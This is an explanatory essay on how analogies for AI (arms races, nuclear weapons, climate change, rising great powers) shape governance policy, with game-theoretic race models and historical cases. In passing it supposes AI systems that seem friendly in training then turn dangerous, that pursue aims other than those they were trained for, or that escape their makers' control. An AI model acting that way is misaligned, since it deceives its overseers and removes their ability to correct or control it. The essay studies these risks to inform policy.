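# Analogies for advanced AI development and the policies they imply

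## What a comparison for AI claims and how it leads to policy

People often argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) by analogy. They compare its development to an arms race, a contest between great powers, the making and control of nuclear weapons, or climate change. Others compare it to a change in the social environment, meaning the incentives, institutions, information and other actors that people and organisations have to adapt to. The choice matters because people who apply an analogy to AI tend to adopt the policies that go with it. Governments in an arms race try to win it or negotiate an end to it, while governments facing climate change set up scientific panels and bargain for decades over who pays.

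The debate covers both existing AI systems and hypothetical ones such as *superintelligence*, the usual name for AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Compute* means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, together with the chips that supply it. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, has uses across the economy and changes many other activities. Many writers already consider AI to be one.

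METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, though METR does not trust its measurements beyond 16 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. Research is a harder test. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found that AI agents could do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results.

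### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar thing, the *source case*, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the *target case*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the argument in three steps. The source resembles the target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. Thomas Reid argued this way in 1785 for life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Since the Earth supports life, Reid thought it was not unreasonable to suppose that they might too.

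The word "might" is needed because the conclusion does not follow with certainty. How much support it gets depends on two kinds of relation, which the philosopher Mary Hesse pictured in a table with one column for each case. The relations across the table are resemblances between the cases, such as the fact that Earth and Mars both have moons. The relations down each column are connections within a single case, such as any link between having a moon and supporting life. Without such a link, the resemblances are irrelevant to the conclusion, however many there are.

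Two things can share a real similarity that is irrelevant to the conclusion drawn from it. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments: each thing bears the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and it passes along a chain. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that congruent line segments do too.

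The same failure can be harder to spot with AI. Nuclear and AI programmes are both expensive, depend on scarce specialists and interest the military. But expense and military interest did not make nuclear programmes possible to inspect, so sharing those features doesn't show that AI programmes could be inspected too. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons came to concentrate on physical things that outsiders can monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. The argument for inspecting AI therefore depends on whether AI development has a physical ingredient of the same kind. Chips are the obvious candidate, and someone could make a decent argument by showing that they would serve this purpose, but not merely by showing that AI is costly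 and dangerous.

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Two software companies do not look much like two navies, but the comparison with a naval race may still be a good one if each company speeds up because the other has done so.

Textbook rules of thumb say that an analogy is stronger when the two cases share more similarities, and weaker when they differ more or we know less about them. They also say that a modest conclusion needs less support than a bold one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these rules can conflict, and that nobody has found an acceptable formal rule for deciding when an analogical inference is good. Reid's argument, for example, divided later logicians. Susan Stebbing thought it "not unplausible" because Reid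 claimed so little, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we know so little about the planets. Analogies for AI can draw either reaction. A rough parallel may be enough to justify considering the modest claim that advanced AI might threaten everyone, as nuclear weapons do. The claim that states should therefore found an inspectorate like the nuclear one is bolder, and most of what there is to know about advanced AI is still unknown.

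An analogy can also identify an idea worth investigating without giving it any definite probability. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electrical fluid of the laboratory, including their colour, crooked path and noise. He knew that metal points attract the fluid, guessed that they would also attract lightning, and called for a test, writing, "Let the experiment be made." Advocates of particular analogies for AI have been slower to call for tests.

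### What leaders do with a comparison

*Analogies at War* (1992), by the international relations scholar Yuen Foong Khong, examines how American leaders used analogies in deciding to fight in Vietnam. Khong argues that an analogy helps leaders define the situation, judge what is at stake and find a remedy. It then helps them assess whether that remedy will succeed, whether it is morally right and what its dangers are.

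President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers used the Korean War of 1950–53 in all six ways. They saw the fighting in South Vietnam as aggression by a communist North, as in Korea, though another observer might have seen a civil war. They therefore believed the credibility of American protection everywhere was at stake. American force had saved South Korea, so they chose it as the remedy and expected it to save South Vietnam. They also thought it was plainly right to defend the victim of an attack. But they feared that China would intervene, as it had in Korea when American troops came near its border. Khong argues that this fear explains why, in 1965, Johnson bombed the North gradually and sent large ground forces to the South but rejected harsher options that might have brought China in.

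George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued at the time against the parallel between Korea and Vietnam. He said that in Korea the United States had United Nations backing and was defending a stable government, whose soldiers were willing to fight, against an open invasion. In Vietnam it had no such backing, the Saigon government was shaky, and the enemy was infiltrating gradually. Ball thought the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a better guide. Each difference he cited was relevant because it affected whether intervention would succeed, but he lost the argument.

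Khong argues that the Korean analogy shaped officials' decisions about Vietnam and wasn't only used to justify them. He points out that it appears in their private papers as well as their speeches, and that it explains details that broader motives don't. A general policy of containing communism can account for the decision to intervene, but it doesn't explain much about why Johnson escalated in the particular, cautious way he did. This is good evidence, though it comes from one war and one circle of officials. It is also hard to separate the influence of Korea from that of geography, since China bordered North Vietnam and officials could have seen that risk without the analogy.

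The six uses apply fairly easily to AI. For an official who sees AI as the new atomic bomb, the comparison gives a description of the situation (a decisive weapon), a stake (national survival) and a choice of remedies with a track record (a crash programme, or a treaty with inspectors). The official has all of this before anyone has looked at how AI systems work or who owns them.

### The supply of comparisons

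Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) lists 55 comparisons that officials could draw on and sorts them into five groups. They concern what AI is (a brain, an alien, a piece of software), how it operates (an evolutionary process, an agent), how people relate to it (as a tool, an animal or a slave), how it is used (a weapon, a judge, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a force that shifts incentives).

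Maas looks at which issues each analogy brings to policymakers' attention. If they treat AI as a product, product safety law seems to cover it, although that law does little about risks that arise during development. If they treat it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, they focus on proliferation and races between states. If they treat it as the new electricity, they focus on productivity and who gets the income. People also disagreed over what to compare data to. Those who called it "oil" thought of it as the property of whoever extracted it, those who called it "sunlight" wanted everyone to share it, and those who called it "labour" wanted to give rights to the individuals who produce it.

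In court, the choice of comparison can directly affect whether a company is liable for the same chatbot text. American law shields online services from liability for what their users post. An AI chatbot's maker may get some of that protection if judges regard the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for falsehoods it produces if they regard it as the author of its own text.

Maas declines to say which comparisons are best, arguing that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for the metaphor itself, but the arguments people build on it can be wrong. "AI is like oil" may be neither true nor false, but the conclusion "so the country with the most of it will win" can be false. The Institute for Law & AI review does warn that a comparison may leave out a key trait of the technology or ascribe to it traits that it lacks,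 and that a bad comparison is difficult to dislodge once lawmakers have relied on it.

Seven of the commonest comparisons show how partial the fit usually is.

| Comparison | A resemblance | A difference |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | AI may reason in ways foreign to humans | People build AI and train it on human writing |
| The brain | Both are networks of simple units, and ability grows with size | Companies own the artificial networks, and can read and edit every connection |
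| The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with AI as a further layer | Both help a person to plan and predict | The neocortex cannot work apart from its owner; AI increasingly can |
| Electricity | Industries of every kind use it, and most buy it as a service | Electric current is uniform, well understood and has no goals |
| The Industrial Revolution | Machines take over work, and labour and capital quarrel over the gains | AI replaces thought more than muscle, and probably faster |
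| Nuclear fission | A process may feed on itself, and control may work through a narrow supply chain | Private companies lead, and copying gets easier with time |
| Climate change | Restraint costs the one who practises it and benefits everybody | Scientists agree less about the danger, and change comes much faster |

Even analogies in neighbouring rows can lead to different policies. Electrification gave factories a better source of power and caused little fear of mass unemployment. The Industrial Revolution put many labourers out of work, and for about its first fifty years the gains went to the owners of capital while real wages stagnated or fell. A minister who compares AI only to electricity would plan for new industries but might not plan for the people who lose out.

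### The case for giving most of them up

Some participants in the debate over AI risk would drop most of these comparisons and argue from explicit models of AI instead. They object that people mistake analogies for arguments, and that an analogy makes listeners feel they understand a mechanism that nobody has described.

A comparison between AI and an animal needs a reason for choosing that animal. A family can raise a chimpanzee kindly from infancy, and it may still maul someone as an adult. Some people argue that an AI system that seems friendly during training could turn dangerous in the same way. But people also raise golden retrievers, which rarely attack anyone. Unless something about how developers train AI makes the result more like an ape than a dog, the speaker has chosen the animal for the conclusion it suggests. A comparison with human evolution has a similar weakness. Natural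 selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet modern humans do not make descendants their chief aim, so an AI system might also end up with aims other than those its developers trained it for. One could equally compare training to what a person learns in a lifetime, and expect a different result.

The critics also find that analogies receive uneven scrutiny. People who worry about AI readily explain that it is unlike a toaster or map software because programmers design those by hand, whereas a modern AI system's behaviour emerges from training. That explanation is sound, but the same people often accept the chimpanzee analogy without examining it.

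The critics still see a use for analogies, which can show that something is possible. The chimpanzee example shows that good treatment does not guarantee good behaviour. But it cannot show that AI is likely to behave badly, and policy usually depends on how likely things are.

Several replies have some force. The systems in dispute do not exist yet, so nobody has the explicit model that is supposed to replace the comparisons. Those who claim to do without comparisons tend to say that they are extrapolating from current trends, but they then describe AI systems that are born into our society, shaped by it and gradually at home in it, which closely resembles a picture of children. They can answer that they only ever offered it as a picture. An open comparison at least makes its assumptions explicit, so opponents can challenge them. A physics textbook may also liken an electromagnetic field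 to a shaking string, even though a field cannot be plucked, because the two need only be alike in the respect under discussion.

A more surprising defence of comparing AI to aliens is that the comparison mostly conveys that we do not know what to expect. A comparison with today's chatbots looks much safer because they are familiar, but that familiarity can make people overconfident that future systems will behave like present ones. The critics doubt that the alien comparison is so neutral, because most listeners associate aliens with films.

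On balance, analogies may help us find hypotheses about AI, as their defenders argue, but the critics are right that we need other evidence to judge whether those hypotheses are probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that we judge an analogy by how well its source and target match, but a model by how well it makes sense of the data. Comparisons of AI with arms races or treaties are easier to turn into models, or at least to check, than comparisons with apes, provided someone first states the assumptions behind them. Game theorists have formal models of races with payoffs that can be varied, and historians have records of what states promised and what they did.

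### Control, timing and coordination

Three questions reveal most of those assumptions: who can steer the technology (control), how fast and how suddenly its effects come (timing), and whether the parties can keep an agreement (coordination).

A government's ability to control a technology depends a great deal on whether the technology has physical parts it can restrict. Vermeer compares AI with four earlier technologies: nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The American government tried to restrict the export of encryption, but encryption consists of algorithms and software, which spread anyway. AI relies on chips and large data centres, which are physical, but the finished model is a file of numbers, its *weights*, which anyone who obtains a copy can copy again. If the chips matter most, a government can license and monitor their use, but if dangerous models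 can run on ordinary computers once the weights are out, it should concentrate on defences.

*Timing* determines whether a policy has to be ready beforehand. Governments can watch for harm that builds up slowly and correct course, but the laws, inspectors and emergency powers needed for sudden harm must exist before it happens. Vermeer's list of characteristics that matter for governance should include speed but doesn't. By the dates in his account, twelve years passed between the first use of nuclear weapons in 1945 and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and another eleven before the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. An AI regime on the same timetable would be ready in time if the worst dangers are thirty years off, but too late if they are five years off.

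*Coordination* can change over time, even within the same broad field. In the 1970s biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that spliced together the DNA of different organisms until they understood the risks. University and industrial laboratories everywhere respected the pause, and at the Asilomar conference of 1975 a Soviet delegation joined the consensus on how to resume. Four decades later scientists called for a similar halt to editing human embryos. A researcher in China went ahead anyway and announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. When some leading scientists then proposed a worldwide moratorium, others opposed it. By that time the dispute was about ethics as well as safety, and scientists no longer had a consensus.

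Vermeer therefore makes his recommendations conditional. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical assets that outsiders can monitor, an international regime like the nuclear one may suit it. If it carries little risk, looser governance like the Internet's may suit it. If it is dangerous and easy to obtain, safety may have to depend on norms among researchers, as it did with genetic engineering. Much of the public argument comes from people who already assume they know which conditions hold. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A joint statement published by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, calls for openness and broad access. Others have asked for a moratorium.

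Changing one assumption can change the policy, even if the others stay the same. If a few states control the supply of advanced chips, dangerous capabilities are at least a decade away, and rivals would keep an agreement they could verify, a treaty with inspectors looks sensible. If the rivals would cheat, export controls replace the treaty, because one side can use its control of chips to deny them to the other. If the rivals are trustworthy but the capabilities are only two years away, there is hardly time to ratify a treaty, and governments would want an informal pause or emergency powers first. If anyone can train a dangerous system on cheap hardware, inspectors have no clear sites to inspect, even with honest signatories and plenty of time, and the money is better spent on helping society withstand such systems. Four advisers could each hold a different one of these views while agreeing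 on how dangerous AI is.

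## Arms-race comparisons tested by game theory

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up military power chiefly in response to each other. People who compare AI development to one usually assume that there is a prize for arriving first, that the winner will control what it builds, and that the rivals cannot trust each other to hold back. These assumptions lead to a policy of going fast, keeping the work secret, and denying the rival whatever it needs to catch up. In 2022 the United States tightened its limits on exporting advanced chips to China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Its aim would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

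The prize in this argument is usually a *decisive strategic advantage*. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance over those without it, and that a country only months behind might never catch up.

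In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates four claims that advocates of racing often conflate: that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States could get it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and that trying would still be its best choice after its rivals had reacted. A country can finish ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if neither had raced, so evidence that the United States could win is not enough to establish the last claim.

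Game theory is the natural tool for examining the arms-race comparison, because game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They have to state what each outcome is worth to each player, so anyone can change those values and see whether the policy advice changes.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, whatever precautions the losers took, so a winner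 with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the *enmity* between them. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All *n* teams then face the same problem and choose the same safety level *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, where *µ* is the maximum capability. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* times the enmity *e*. But the team would have won some races anyway, and those wins are now riskier,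 which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50%. That probability rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and an enmity of 0.5. It also falls as the maximum capability rises, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains little by being careless.

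These results count against a policy of speed and secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods that give careless teams little advantage.

They also find that information can make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team learns its own capability but nobody else's. A weak team then knows it will probably lose. Recklessness can only hurt it in the rare case where it wins, so it takes the risk in case every other team is weak too. The most capable team still wins in equilibrium, so most of the danger comes from races in which every team is weak.

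If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between the two most capable. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and has a safety level of *s*, which is its probability of avoiding disaster. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if the leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e* or less. When the enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, any safety level above 0.3 would give the second team a reason to overtake, so the leader chooses 0.3 and the race ends in disaster 70% of the time.

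The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, while a team that knows more can be reckless only when that is to its advantage. Whether it is safer for teams to share what they know or keep it to themselves depends partly on the enmity between them, as the table shows.

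In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers knew almost nothing about how hard the problem was. That is less true now that companies publish their models' scores on shared tests. The practical choice today is between secrecy and openness, and secrecy has the further drawback of making agreements harder to reach.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine the same choice for states developing a dangerous military technology. They find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn they are close. Public information is less dangerous than private information overall, except in a highly *decisive* race, where even a small lead makes victory much more likely. People who compare AI to an arms race usually imagine a highly decisive race. If they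 are right, openness about capabilities could increase the danger.

### When safer technology raises the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that, unlike the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*, can delay deploying a technology until they understand it better. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can make, or deploy a weaker version that it understands well. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows partly by luck, so a state that is behind may catch up.

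Research that makes the powerful version safer can raise the total risk in this model. Suppose, for illustration, that a state can deploy a modest version with a 5% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 30% risk. It thinks 30% is too dangerous and chooses the modest version. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 15%, and the state switches to it, which triples the risk that everyone faces. The research would make the world safer only if it brought the powerful version's risk below 5%.

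When a technology becomes safer, states may respond by deploying more powerful and dangerous versions of it. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and a familiar example is a driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes. Risk compensation cannot happen if states already deploy their most powerful versions, because they have nothing more dangerous to switch to. States are more likely to deploy those versions when enmity is high. Partial safety improvements are therefore most reliably useful between bitter enemies, and they can backfire between rivals who are still holding back.

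The common assumption that a race is most dangerous when the rivals are close fits the findings of Emery-Xu and his co-authors, and also the case in *Racing to the Precipice* where everyone's capability is known. But Stafford and colleagues find that it depends on the rivals. If enmity is only moderate, or the state behind is weak, that state doesn't deploy a risky technology until it has caught up, so closing the gap raises the risk. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it gambles on the technology because it is behind. Catching up then makes it more careful, since it can reach the same performance with a version it understands better.

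This matters for policies that deny a rival inputs, such as export controls. Controls may persuade a rival to stop competing if they leave it far behind, but could push it to gamble, as in the model, if they leave it only a little behind. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to justify widening or narrowing gaps. They prefer measures that reduce enmity, which never raise the risk in their model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) describes another approach, in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Keeping such a pact can be in both sides' interest, although if the prize is large, it works only for some sizes of gap.

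### A worked example

Most of the dispute over whether AI development is an arms race is about how much each outcome is worth. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates.

Two developers each choose to be careful or to race. A developer values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at *v* and a disaster at 0. (In the earlier model's terms, *v* is 1 minus the enmity.) A developer that races always beats a careful one; otherwise, each is equally likely to win. The probability of disaster is 5% if both are careful and 40% if at least one races.

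If both developers are careful, each can expect a payoff of 0.95 × (1 + *v*)/2. A developer that races against a careful rival can expect 0.6. The table gives the expected payoff of each choice for two values of *v*.

| Own choice | Rival careful, *v* = 0 | Rival races, *v* = 0 | Rival careful, *v* = 0.5 | Rival races, *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.475 | 0 | 0.7125 | 0.3 |
| Race | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

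When *v* is 0, racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does: 0.6 rather than 0.475 if the rival is careful, and 0.3 rather than 0 if it races. Both sides therefore race and get 0.3, though they would each get 0.475 if both were careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

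When *v* is 0.5, the best reply to a careful rival is to be careful (0.7125 against 0.6), while the best reply to a racing one is still to race (0.45 against 0.3). This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for a rabbit if he expects the others to desert him. Two rivals in a stag hunt may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

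The game changes from one kind to the other when *v* is about 0.26. It can also change if racing becomes more dangerous. Even if *v* is 0, racing against a careful rival stops being worthwhile once the risk of disaster from racing exceeds 52.5%. If *v* is 0.5, the threshold is about 29%.

People can assign different values to *v* in the same race. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in TIME in 2023 that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal. The companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even though the public, if it could choose for them, would be in a stag hunt. That is a reason for governments to regulate the companies, and a reason to be suspicious when a company claims that the public shares its stake in winning.

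### Whether restraint can last

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to hold back would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy. *Breakout time* is how long a party that abandons an agreement needs to obtain the forbidden capability. If AI systems can rapidly improve other AI systems, breakout time might be very short, and fear alone that the other side was about to race would give each side reason to race.

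Hunter Ash, writing on social media in 2026, adds that nuclear deterrence offers no guide. A country can build nuclear weapons and not use them, but people who fear superintelligence think building it and using it are the same act. A side that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that unless the risk of disaster is well over 50%, neither side can risk holding back.

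The worked example gives almost the same figure, 52.5%, when *v* is 0. But in that example, careful developers still build the AI, and the rival gets it first half the time. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, considers the case where restraint means that nobody builds it at all. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. Winning is a gain of *W*, disaster is a loss of *D*, and the probability of disaster is *q*. A side that builds while the other holds back can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building has a negative expected value when the risk is above 10%. Ash's 50% is correct only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. The essay notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have both put the risk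 at 10% or more.

The cost of losing doesn't appear in that formula, because a side cannot lose to a rival that isn't building. The essay treats this as an answer to Ash, but it is only a partial one, because the cost of losing matters again as soon as a side doubts its rival. Suppose the risk is 20% and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71%. Ash's fear of losing therefore makes it harder for the two sides to trust each other enough to hold back, though the game is still a stag hunt and not a prisoner's dilemma.

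Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a *trust dilemma*. They accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive, but argue that these assumptions make racing dangerous. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent might attack before that happens. In their view, only a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities could give one country a decisive lead, and such a jump would also make the system harder to control. Even if the country kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and democracy might not survive.

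In the worked example, the assumption that lowers *v* to 0 also raises the risk of disaster and makes winning worth less. This is a strong argument against believing both that the winner takes everything and that racing is fairly safe. But it doesn't by itself prove that the game is a trust dilemma, because a government could accept every step of the argument, put the risk of disaster at 40%, and still find racing the better choice.

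One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on trust. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It builds anyway because it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. If inspections brought that 20% below 10%, the United States would hold back, even if it cared no more about the rest of humanity than before.

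Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because both sides have so much to lose from racing. The example supports them only in part, since weak verification is enough only when racing is much worse than restraint. When *v* is 0.5 and racing carries a 40% risk of disaster, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to be careful. If the risk is 60%, that threshold falls to 24%. But if the risk is 40% and *v* is 0.3, the threshold is 92%, although the game is still a stag hunt.

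The argument against secrecy is more convincing. If spies can steal the results of a secret American project, China keeps up and the United States gains little. If they can't, China may use force to stop the project. The project would also be hard to hide, because it would currently need enormous data centres.

Grace's *TIME* article compares AI to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them thinks that he could sprint more carefully than Bob, and that Bob might sprint anyway. The comparison captures the shared danger, since everyone falls in together. It also assumes that there are enough riches for everyone, which means setting *v* close to 1. In the worked example, racing never beats being careful when *v* is 1. Someone who thinks that the first to arrive will take everything has no reason to accept the comparison.

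Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is good for them. Chess champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but if all the prizes are for draughts, they aren't in a chess tournament. In the same way, companies may be racing to build AI even though racing isn't in their interest. She imagines several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers.

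The distinction is useful, but the Trojan horse analogy makes holding back look safer than it is. A city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers hidden in its neighbour's horse. But a superintelligence that escaped its makers wouldn't stay within their country, and makers who kept control of it might dominate everyone else. In the worked example, a careful developer whose rival races gets only 0.6*v*. The thin-ice analogy better reflects this risk of holding back.

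*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) identifies three dangers for the United States: it could lose the race, start a war or lose control of what it builds. The paper draws on *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues that racing takes time and money from safety research and encourages secrecy that shuts out public debate, and that spying may make any lead short-lived. If a lead doesn't last, losing is less terrible, *v* is higher, and restraint is easier to keep.

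Rendall and his co-authors also discuss the opposite attitude, expressed in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Someone with this attitude sets *v* below 0. If *v* is −0.5, racing against a careful rival is the better choice until the risk of disaster exceeds about 76%. Evidence about the danger may do little to persuade officials who hold this view, and it would be more useful to convince them that losing would be less bad than they think.

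Rendall and colleagues want countries to share what they learn about keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The idea is sensible, but the risk compensation that Stafford and his co-authors describe could undermine it if the shared methods were good enough to persuade a cautious government to build a superintelligence but not good enough to make building one safe.

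None of these arguments fully answers Aschenbrenner's point about breakout. The worked example can't capture it because both sides choose once, simultaneously. Suppose instead that a careful developer has some chance of catching a cheating rival early enough to race it on equal terms. When *v* is 0, cheating yields 0.6 if the cheat isn't caught and 0.3 if it is, while being careful yields 0.475. Restraint can therefore last, even in what started as a prisoner's dilemma, if inspectors catch more than about 42% of cheats in time. But Aschenbrenner is right if the first few weeks of cheating give a permanent lead, because inspectors would then never catch a cheat in time.

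A lead might not be permanent. Mateusz doubts that the United States could get a decisive advantage soon. He points out that it failed to impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite being far stronger than its opponents. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal have only Stone Age technology, yet outsiders have never established lasting contact with them. Outsiders had little to gain there, as Mateusz admits, and none of these cases involved anything like a superintelligence. But they do show that a much stronger power can't always control its opponent without unacceptable losses.

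The critics have shown that a race can be dangerous and profitable for the winner without being a prisoner's dilemma, but they have not shown that the AI race is a stag hunt. Whether it is one depends on how dangerous racing is, how bad losing would be, and how long a cheater would need to get ahead, none of which can be learned from a payoff table.

### Whether states are arming

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, makes a separate objection to the comparison, arguing that military spending on AI doesn't meet the definition of an arms race. His claim is about what armed forces are doing, whereas the game theorists study which choices would benefit the competitors. Both could be right, because the model in *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't require the teams to be armed forces. Two companies that want the same customers could cut back on safety just as the model predicts.

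Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the two governments are behaving like Cold War nuclear rivals. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. China, at least in public, does not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, though they warn that American talk of a race may push it to try. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

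If Scharre is right, a treaty limited to military AI would miss most of what worries people, because companies could keep racing outside it. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart and inspectors would see too much that governments want to keep secret. They would limit an agreement to projects aimed at superintelligence, which they expect to be easier to recognise as long as such projects need the largest data centres.

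## Great-power comparisons tested by the history of rising states

People who compare AI development with great-power politics usually mean that AI will decide which state leads the world, so China's progress in AI matters to the United States the way Germany's industrial growth mattered to Britain before 1914. Less often, they mean that advanced AI systems will be like a new great power, which humans will have to fight, bargain with or trade with.

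Treating a rival state as the rising power and treating AI itself as the rising power can imply opposite policies. A government that fears a rival state wants the most powerful AI it can get, while one that fears AI shares an interest with its rival, because both face the same new power. The evidence also differs, since historians have five centuries of records about rising states, but there has never been a non-human power to negotiate with.

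### Why rising and leading states fight

The main account of how rising states come to fight leading ones is *power transition theory*, which A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958). The strongest state arranges the international order to suit itself and its friends. Other states industrialise later, and some grow faster. If one of them dislikes the order and becomes nearly as strong as the leader, it may go to war to change it. Organski therefore expected the most danger when two states are about equal. The older balance-of-power theory holds the opposite, that equals deter each other.

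Organski's successors treat a challenger as the leader's equal once it has 80% of the leader's power. But Jack Levy points out in his contribution to *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) that they haven't settled who starts wars between the two, or when. Organski thought that the challenger attacks before it overtakes the leader. In 1980 he and Jacek Kugler studied more wars and concluded that it attacks afterwards. A challenger that attacks early will probably lose, so it has good reason to wait, which gives the leader a reason to strike first. Levy adds that tests of Organski's theory rarely include the challenger's dissatisfaction, which Organski considered essential, and that scholars disagree on how to measure it.

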